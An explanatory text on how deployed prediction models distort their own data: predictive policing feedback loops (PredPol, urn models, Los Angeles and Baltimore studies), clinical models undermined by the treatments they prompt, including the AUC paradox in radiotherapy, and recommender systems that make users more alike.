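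PredPol, the best-known forecasting system, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in each small area at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

where μ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over its past incidents, which happened at times *tᵢ*. Each incident raises the forecast, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The parameter θ is the number of further crimes that one incident triggers on average. The reasoning is that a burglar who succeeds on one street may well come back to it. The formula uses no information about residents, but it also treats every recorded incident as equally good evidence of crime. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an objection to the earthquake analogy, which is that seismographs are everywhere and so detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Police officers are not everywhere.

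### Drug crime in Oakland

To measure how skewed police records are, researchers need a second source of data on the same crimes. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug use because health surveys also measure it. They combined a demographically matched synthetic population of Oakland, California, with a 2011 national survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. The estimated users were distributed across the city roughly in line with the population, but the drug arrests in 2010 police records were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

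Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm reproduced a skew that was already in the records. This part of the study contains no feedback loop, because the flagged squares had no effect on the records.

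A second simulation added the feedback loop. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, the simulation increased the crime recorded there by 20%, and the algorithm used the larger figure in its later forecasts. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in Oakland.

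Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that it learns from crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were also crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. She added that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative records would become unrepresentative once patrols found extra crime in the flagged squares.

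That reply is sound but limited. Drug possession is close to the worst case for a feedback loop, because few people phone the police about it, so nearly all the evidence comes from patrols. Burglary is a much milder case. Lum also correctly points out that some neighbourhoods report less crime than others. A fixed difference in reporting would bias a forecast, but it is not a feedback loop.

### Two districts and an urn

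Ensign and colleagues studied what such a system learns in the long run, using a model with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. Every day the model draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the district that matches its colour. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate. If the officer finds one, the model adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

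Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with two balls for each. Five days might go like this:

| Day | District patrolled | Crime found | A balls | B balls | Chance of patrolling A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | A | yes | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | B | no | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | A | yes | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | A | no | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | A | yes | 5 | 2 | 71% |

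District A now looks more than twice as dangerous as B because of a few chance draws. If the draws continue, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random level. Ensign and colleagues show that this level follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If each district starts with two balls, there is a 31% chance that one of them permanently gets more than three quarters of the patrols.

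A longer history makes the outcome less random but doesn't help the officer learn the true crime rates. The two Oakland districts with the most drug records had 609 and 379 incidents. If their true crime rates were equal, an urn that started with those numbers would almost certainly settle with the first district's share within about three percentage points of 62%. In this case the loop would not amplify the old imbalance, but it would preserve it however much data came in later.

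When the crime rates differ, the outcome is no longer random. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn will end up sending the officer there every time. The number of balls of each colour grows in proportion to how many are already in the urn, but B's grows at a rate a tenth higher, so given enough time nearly all the balls are B's.

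But it can take an extremely long time. If we start with 100 balls of each colour and ignore chance, then when A has 1,000 balls, B has about 1,260 and gets 56% of the patrols, only a few points too many. Reaching this stage takes nearly 20,000 patrols. B would not get 90% until A had about 350 billion balls. For two districts this similar, the theorem has little practical importance as long as the system keeps all its old records.

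Forgetting old incidents speeds up the feedback, because new incidents then make up more of the total. PredPol gives less weight to older crimes and trains only on data from a limited period, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated urns that lose 1% of their balls each day. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates, which gave 3.69 incidents a day in the busiest district and 2.82 in the next. The urns converged on sending every patrol to the busiest district, although its correct share was 56.7%.

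Reported incidents weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reported incidents count as much as discovered ones, the formula of Ensign and colleagues puts the busiest district's share at 59.9%. When that district is paired with a randomly chosen one, its share is 65.9% when it should be 61.0%. These shares are still wrong, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise, but an error of three to five points is far less serious than sending every patrol to one district. The result assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate. In simulations of PredPol itself, the forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

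### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction that gives a discovery less weight the more likely the patrol was to be in that district. Suppose that, out of 100 patrols, 90 go to A and 10 go to B, and that officers find a crime on one patrol in ten in either district. They report nine incidents in A and one in B. With the correction, the system discards each A incident with probability 90% and each B incident with probability 10%. On average it keeps 0.9 incidents from each district, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

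In general, if *p* is the probability of patrolling A, the chance of adding an A record is *p* × λ_A × (1 − *p*), and the chance of adding a B record is (1 − *p*) × λ_B × *p*. Both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so the records grow in the ratio of the true crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give more weight to people who were less likely to be sampled. Reported incidents don't need to be discounted.

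A police force could apply the correction without access to the forecasting software by filtering the records before they go into it. Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the filter, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not converge to the right values. With it, they fluctuated considerably around those values.

The filter works only if every district has some chance of being patrolled. In the simulation, the program chose districts at random, with probability proportional to their predicted crime. In ordinary use, officers using PredPol go to the places with the highest predictions, so a low-ranked street may have no chance of a patrol. The filter then has no discovered incidents from that street to keep, and no weighting can replace them. A police force that wanted to use the filter would have to send some patrols to places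 where the model predicts little crime.

The filter also doesn't correct records that were skewed for other reasons. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rate, and they warn that their solution might not work otherwise. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police, regardless of how much crime there was.

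The urn also leaves out crime prevention, the main reason for patrolling. If patrols deter burglars, a burglary forecast partly undermines itself, because sending patrols to the places it flags reduces calls from those places. For drug possession, the same patrols increase the number of recorded offences. So the feedback loop could run in opposite directions for the two crimes, even with the same software and officers.

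### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles Police Department tested the aftershock algorithm in three of its divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the results, along with those of a second trial in Kent, England. Each day the Los Angeles officers received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which.

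With average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and by 3.5% on the analysts' days. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, presents the 7.4% as a statistically significant improvement over the analysts. But *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) says the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better, even though two of its authors had worked on the original trial.

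Their own study compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The racial and ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division did not change significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests nearly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
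|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes contained about two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime were about the same or lower, which supports their explanation. But the study compares patrol locations chosen by the algorithm with those chosen by analysts, who may have had biases of their own. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests were already biased under both methods, or whether the algorithm led to more stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

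The trial is good evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's. It provides very little evidence about the effects of repeated retraining, mainly because the algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles using crimes that the public had reported. The forecast did not use arrests made in the boxes, so the trial lacked the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated.

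Randomly assigning days also hides slow changes. The algorithm's days and the analysts' days took place in the same division and contributed to the same crime records. If patrols had gradually distorted those records, both sets of maps would have been affected, and comparing them could have missed the distortion. The trial also lasted only 167 to 239 days in each division, and Semsar and colleagues note that the arrest study didn't examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time. To test for that, a police force would have to assign each division to one method or the other for years and track where the boxes went.

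The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to reported crime, and say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. Ensign and colleagues find that the feedback loop weakens as the system gives less weight to incidents that police discover. Both leave open how much of the data in deployed systems comes from patrols.

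### Predictions from deployed systems, and Baltimore

The Markup (2021), an American news outlet that investigates technology, noted that there were few independent studies of predictive policing because the companies had not released their raw data, and that even Lum and Isaac had not used predictions from a working deployment. The Markup did analyse such predictions. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) summarises its findings, reporting that the number of predictions was often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. This is field evidence that the forecasts were concentrated, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop caused this. Skewed records from before the software arrived, or real differences in crime, could produce the same pattern.

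The newest work on the loop is again a simulation. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, one using the last month of crime and the other using a year or more. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers together had a 75% chance. They ran eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. In the half without public reports, only detected crimes went into the next day's forecast. In the other half, a random 40% of all crimes also went in as public reports.

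PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and in most of them it also had the smallest gap between black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight. The same happened in six settings for the one-month version of hot spots policing and in three for the longer version. So a city that went back to these older methods would not necessarily escape the feedback loop. Using a longer history seems to slow the drift, as it does in the urn model.

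Patrols drifted towards black neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. This weakens the common assumption that the feedback loop always increases policing of minorities. The simulation doesn't show what would happen in Baltimore itself, because Semsar and colleagues assumed that police records list every crime, that every neighbourhood reports crime at the same rate and that patrols deter no one.

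### Which systems are still in use?

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol's software in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, an early customer, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. Police still use predictive methods, however. *FairSense* (2025), a study of long-term fairness that includes another simulation of the policing loop, cites a National Institute of Justice survey in which over 70% of agencies reported using predictive crime maps. That category is broad and may include fairly simple hot-spot maps.

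In January 2026, Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* described a government project to build an interactive map of England and Wales that would predict theft, anti-social behaviour, knife crime and other violence. The government has put £4 million into the project, expected prototypes by April 2026 and wants the map in use by 2030. Police usually learn of thefts from victims, but they often find knives by searching people. If the map counts those searches as evidence of where knife crime happens, it will have the feedback loop that the Los Angeles trial avoided.

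In June the Home Office also launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million in funding over three years. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* lists digital evidence, deepfakes, retail crime and tool theft among the centre's first-year priorities.

No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed a police force's records through repeated rounds of forecasting and patrol. Some of the newest reported systems select people instead of places. Exame's *Polícia do Reino Unido desenvolve ferramenta de IA para prever crimes* (2026) reports, citing a Wired investigation, that a British police tool estimates who is likely to be involved in crime and that internal audits found some of its results unreliable. In September, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page cited a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and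 pass the results to local police, who then pull drivers over. If those units learn from what the searches find, they will learn only from incidents that police discover, because nobody reports what is in a car that the police didn't stop.

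## How can a clinical model spoil its own data by being used?

Police records miss crimes in places where the model didn't direct patrols. Hospital records, by contrast, can lose evidence because staff did act on the model's warning and prevented the harm, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 review by Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example. A model predicts whether a ward patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will develop hypotension (very low blood pressure) within six hours. When the predicted risk is high, doctors quickly give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient doesn't develop hypotension, and the prediction turns out to be wrong.

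Suppose the model sorts 200 patients with sepsis into two equal groups and predicts a 60% risk of hypotension in one and 20% in the other. Both figures are right for patients who get no early treatment. Doctors treat the whole high-risk group early, and 30 of those 100 patients develop hypotension instead of 60. When predictions are later compared with outcomes, the model will appear to have overestimated that group's risk by a factor of two, because doctors used it to prevent 30 cases, as the hospital intended.

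Balcarcel and colleagues call such a model a "victim of its own success". They point out that models paired with the most successful treatments may look the least accurate, so doctors may stop trusting them. They suggest measuring how often staff follow a model's advice. If staff nearly always follow it, apparently poor accuracy could be a sign that the model is working.

### Retraining on harm that doctors prevented

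If the hospital doesn't retrain the model, the main danger is that someone will switch it off because it looks inaccurate. The danger of retraining is that it builds the effect of past treatment into the next version.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises a patient's risk of emergency admission to hospital. Suppose 20% of patients on the drug are admitted, compared with 10% of similar patients who don't take it. The first model picks up this difference. Doctors see its scores and take 80% of the users off the drug, which we assume removes all of their extra risk. Among patients who were on the drug when the model scored them, the admission rate falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. A new model fitted to these records will put the drug's extra risk at two percentage points instead of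 ten, although the drug is just as dangerous as before.

The error arises because the training data pair each patient's features at the time of scoring with a later outcome but omit what the doctors did in between. Liley and colleagues describe the same error with influenza. Widespread vaccination makes the risk of flu look low, so someone who reads only the recent figures might conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

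If higher scores lead to more intervention, which lowers risk, then the predictions overshoot in alternating directions as the hospital keeps replacing its model in this way, like the traffic forecasts discussed earlier. Liley and colleagues prove that the predictions can either settle or end up alternating between two values.

In the sepsis ward, suppose doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively the higher their score, so that every ten points of predicted risk lower the actual risk by five points. Their untreated risk of hypotension is 60%. A prediction of 60% brings the actual risk down to 30%, so the retrained model predicts 30%. Doctors then treat less intensively, and the risk rises to 45%. The next versions predict 45%, 37.5% and about 41%, and the predictions settle at 40%. If every ten points lowered the risk by ten, the predictions would keep alternating between 60% and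 0%. Whenever the model predicted 0%, doctors would leave these patients untreated, and 60% of them would develop hypotension.

Even the version that settles is misleading. It correctly predicts that 40% of these patients will develop hypotension when doctors respond to a score of 40%, but a doctor deciding whether to treat someone wants to know the risk without treatment, which is still 60%. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) assumes that people read such scores as the risk under usual care without a model. A model fitted to records from after deployment instead estimates the risk while the old model is guiding treatment, a situation that ends when the new model replaces the old one.

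Liley and colleagues also show that settling doesn't generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes for a given amount of intervention. A hospital can improve how it fits models and still see the models' measured performance get worse, so its managers may turn down a better model.

### Why hospitals retrain anyway

Their analysis assumes that each new model uses only the latest round of data. A hospital could keep its records from before deployment, but those records go out of date. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites EuroSCORE, a model of the risks of heart surgery, which became outdated because patients' outcomes were improving so quickly. Its successor appeared some 13 years later. Jenkins and colleagues argue that clinical models should update continually as new data arrive, and they describe methods that discount old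 data at a chosen rate.

Discarding old incidents sped up the feedback in the urn model of policing, and in a hospital it removes the only records from before anyone acted on the model. Jenkins and colleagues recognize that models affect their own data. They suggest checking each prediction against its outcome as soon as that outcome arrives, but say this needs more research. In the sepsis ward, someone running this check would compare a prediction of 60% with an observed rate of 30% and conclude that the prediction was too high.

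The heart patients and the sepsis patients both did better than predicted, but only the heart model needed lower predictions. Heart surgery had become safer independently of the EuroSCORE predictions, whereas the sepsis patients' risk would go back to 60% without the warnings. Liley and colleagues say that naive retraining treats errors caused by intervention as if the underlying risk had changed. Distinguishing the effects of intervention from a change in underlying risk usually requires observing each patient more often, including after treatment.

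### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Akhil Vaid, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues estimated the size of the problem in a 2023 simulation study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used records of 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* Their models predicted death and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days after admission to intensive care. A summary by the journal's publisher, ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), gives the losses:

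| What the simulated hospital did | Loss in performance |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a kidney injury model, then built a new model that predicts death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Started using both models at the same time | Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

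Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, so a model that loses specificity raises more false alarms.

The kidney example shows that a hospital can have this problem without retraining any model. Kidney injury sometimes leads to death, so a warning that prevents the injury may also prevent a death. The records will then include patients who had early signs of kidney trouble and survived, and a new model that predicts death will learn from them. Its developers may not know that the kidney model influenced their data. Sculley and colleagues describe similar hidden feedback loops.

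When the hospital uses both models at once, the losses occur even if nobody fits a new model, a result Vaid called "a model-eat-model world". Doctors act on one model's predictions, and this changes the outcomes that the other model predicts.

The ranges are wide, and they depend on how often doctors would act on the warnings and how well the treatment would work. Old records can't show either, because these patients' doctors never received the simulated warnings, so the study had to assume both. The losses also don't measure harm to patients. If the kidney warnings save lives, a model that predicts death will look less accurate even though patients are better off. The loss after retraining is more worrying, because later patients get worse predictions.

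Vaid's team recommended that developers simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it, and that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected. Nadkarni said the findings meant that predictive models needed regular maintenance, not that they were unreliable.

### Evidence from working hospitals

Evidence from deployed systems is limited and hard to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that most studies of how clinical models perform over time use research datasets instead of data from live systems. A later study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, compared several models across hospitals but was still retrospective. It found that the match between predicted and observed risk changed for sepsis and delirium. The study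 suggests this happened because hospitals identified these conditions from discharge codes, which staff assign inconsistently and whose rules change. If so, some apparent model drift may come from changes in how the conditions were recorded.

Davis and colleagues examined the stored predictions of two live models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One of them, LACE+, estimates a patient's risk of readmission within 30 days of discharge and is meant for comparing the quality of care. From January 2018 to March 2022, they tracked the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions. There was no significant trend for two and a half years, but the ratio may have declined in the last year. Davis and colleagues say this could mean either that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions or that the model was becoming less accurate. The ratio doesn't show which, and it omits patients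 readmitted elsewhere.

The other model estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days and advises clinicians when a patient arrives. Davis and colleagues measured how many patients the model flagged for each one who went on to have either. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136, because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was 22.

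Successful prevention would also raise this number, because patients whom the staff had helped would count as false alarms. But a rise from 19 to 22 is too small to support that interpretation, and Davis and colleagues describe the original group's figure as stable. Vanderbilt planned to retrain the model on more recent data. Davis and colleagues say the field has not yet solved the problem of how to learn from outcomes that a model's warnings have already changed.

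*A global log for medical AI* (2025) comes closer to observing a feedback loop. It reports on the logs of BEACON, a deployed model whose predictions include respiratory failure. BEACON relies partly on how recently staff ordered laboratory tests, because doctors order more tests when they are worried. A patient's score can therefore fall because the last results are getting old, and staff may take this as a sign of recovery. An earlier test on stored data found only a minor effect of this kind, but the effect in the deployment logs was much larger.

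Alarms in the logs were also associated with later laboratory orders. If the alarms caused the orders, BEACON was influencing the clinical behaviour its own scores depend on, and this could happen within a single patient's stay, without retraining. But *A global log for medical AI* acknowledges that a patient's decline could have both triggered the alarm and independently led the doctor to order the test.

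### Two measures of accuracy

In all the examples so far, the model looks worse after deployment. A model can also look better while patients do worse. To see how, we need to distinguish two measures of accuracy.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people who will have the outcome above people who won't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. If we randomly pick one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher score to the patient who had it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

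Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risks. A model is well calibrated if 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other prediction it makes. A model that gives everyone the average risk is well calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving all of a model's predictions ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged.

In the sepsis ward, early treatment reduces total hypotension cases from 80 to 50. The AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.57 because the treated patients' outcomes are now more like those of the low-risk group. If the treatment had worked better and only 10 of the high-risk patients had developed hypotension, the AUC would be 0.40, which is worse than chance, because the patients the model flagged would have become the safer group.

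Testing the model only on untreated patients often doesn't solve this problem, as *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains. Using everyone's data introduces outcome bias because treatment has changed some of the outcomes, while using only untreated patients' data introduces selection bias because they differ from the treated ones. In the sepsis ward, the untreated patients all have a predicted risk of 20%, so the hospital can't use them to test how well the model ranks patients by risk. A control group or holdout group would solve this but would disadvantage the patients in it.

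### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to give it only to the patients expected to live longest, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. It builds a model that predicts a patient's six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate before treatment.

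Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them low scores and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit and giving it to those who don't.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. The model has learned these rates exactly. The centre then stops giving radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, and only 20 of those 100 patients survive that long.

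| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 of 100 survive | 40 of 100 survive | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 survive | 20 of 100 survive | 40% | 0.71 |

Calculating the AUC means pairing every survivor with every patient who died. When everyone is treated, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, which is true of 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs. It ranks 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs incorrectly. The other 4,800 are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60.

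After the change there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 60 × 80 = 4,800 correctly and 20 × 40 = 800 incorrectly, and 4,000 are ties. The AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71.

So twenty more patients out of 200 die within six months, yet the model's AUC improves considerably. Withdrawing treatment made the two groups' outcomes more different and therefore easier to rank. A committee that used the AUC to decide whether to keep these two models would switch off the sepsis model and keep the cancer model.

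### What a rising AUC can tell us

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that some models harm a group of patients when a hospital uses them for treatment decisions, yet have the same AUC as before or a higher one. If a treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse on average and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall. This is true whether the model originally ranked patients well or badly, so a strong result in a validation study does not protect against such harm.

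In their setting, the model changes the treatment of only one of two groups. The AUC rises if the outcomes of the two groups move apart and falls if they move closer together. Someone who knows which group's treatment changed can therefore work out whether the patients in it did better or worse:

| What the model predicts, and whom doctors then treat | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
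|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival; treat those likely to have it | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome, such as survival; treat those likely to have it | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; treat those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; treat those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

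The cancer centre belongs in the top row and the sepsis ward in the bottom row. A rising AUC is a good sign in half the rows and a bad one in the rest.

This result depends on strong assumptions that few hospitals meet. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and the treatment and the outcome are also yes or no. Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, doctors follow a cutoff exactly, and the mix of patients stays the same. In a real sepsis ward, doctors were already using their own judgement to treat some patients early, and they will sometimes overrule the model. Scores also take many values, so the treatment of several groups may change at once, and some groups may gain while others lose.

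For these reasons, the table is a poor way to diagnose a real deployment from its AUC alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it only to look back at models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

But the assumptions weaken the main warning much less. One valid counterexample is enough to show that a steady or rising AUC doesn't prove a model is safe, and a more complicated hospital has more ways to produce one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments in which the AUC of harmful models rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, without unusually large treatment effects. Harmful cases also occurred when a treatment helped some patients and hurt others.

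The experiments used no patient data, so they don't show how often hospitals harm patients in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, much as in the radiotherapy example. But they present no evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

### When good calibration means that nothing changed

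A calibration check would have caught the problem at the cancer centre, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. The predictions were based on survival under the old treatment policy, so the gap between predicted and observed survival is an estimate of the new policy's effect. But according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

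Their second theorem shows that if a model is well calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then for every type of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. Calibration on the historical data means that the prediction equals the risk under the old treatment policy. If the same prediction also equals the risk under the new policy, the model hasn't changed the risk for any type of patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, although a doctor could still use it to tell patients what to expect.

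"No effect" here means no average effect among patients with the same recorded features. If a change in treatment saved some patients with fast-growing tumours and killed as many others, calibration would stay perfect. An outside change can also hide the harm from using a model. If better nursing had raised the survival of untreated patients from 20% to 40% in the same year, the centre's model would have seemed well calibrated even though its use was still keeping patients from getting an effective treatment.

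So when a useful model goes live, its calibration should get worse, and what matters is whether patients did better or worse than it predicted. Monitoring rules that focus on predictive performance can miss this, and van Amsterdam and colleagues say American and European regulators' guidance mostly has that focus. Refitting the model, the usual remedy for poor calibration, also removes the evidence. If the cancer centre refits its model on the new records, the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours drops to 20%, which is accurate. The centre continues to withhold radiotherapy, so the next refit gives 20% again and the model has reached a stable point. It now has an AUC of 0.71 and perfect calibration, so its errors no longer give anyone a reason to investigate.

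Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical sequence with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on data from 2020 to 2025, the predicted survival for such patients falls to 0%.

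The sepsis model can recover, though patients are harmed in the process. If retraining lowers its predictions too far, doctors stop treating patients early, hypotension becomes common again, and the next version can learn from the new cases. In the ECMO example, each death matches the prediction, so retraining doesn't correct it. Even if the machines improve so much that most transplant patients would survive on them, the hospital's records will contain no transplant patient who was put on one.

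## Do recommender systems change the behaviour they predict?

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or posts to show people. People can't click on items they never see, so the systems have no record of responses to the items they leave out. The data for the next round of training therefore consist mostly of responses to the last round's choices.

Suppose a film service has two documentaries that viewers like equally. The current model puts one on 1,000 home screens and the other on 50, and a tenth of the people who see either film click on it. The first film gets 100 clicks and the second gets 5. A new model that learns from total clicks will rate the first film twenty times as highly and promote it further. Engineers can avoid this mistake by dividing each film's clicks by the number of screens it appeared on. But the second film's click rate would still be based on only 5 clicks,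 and the first film may have had better positions on the screen.

The designers want people to find things they will be glad to have watched or read, but the logs don't record whether people were glad, so the designers train the model on a proxy such as clicks, comments or minutes watched. If the company then sets its targets in terms of the proxy and rejects changes that lower it, the proxy has replaced the original aim without anyone deciding that it should.

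A recommender changes a person's exposure whenever it displays one item instead of another. It changes their behaviour if they then click on, buy or post something different. It changes their preferences only if they would now choose differently from the same full set of items. Click logs mix all three effects.

### Users who become more alike

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a community of 100 users whose tastes never change. In each round, ten new items appear and every user picks one item. The users can judge fairly well how much they will like something, but they favour items near the top of the list. They multiply each item's apparent value by *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is its position, and pick the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place therefore has to look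 about 6.3 times as good as the top item for a user to prefer it.

The simulation compared four common types of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by their true value to each user. The four common types used an item's popularity, its attributes, the choices of a user's friends, or patterns in everyone's past choices. In one version, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, each recommender retrained every round after the first ten.

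To measure how alike users had become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films, with five in common, the result is 5/15, or a third. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the study compared each result with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

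After a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly more similar, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one raised similarity above that level, and it kept growing without making users better off. Users who got less value from their choices generally behaved more like their neighbours.

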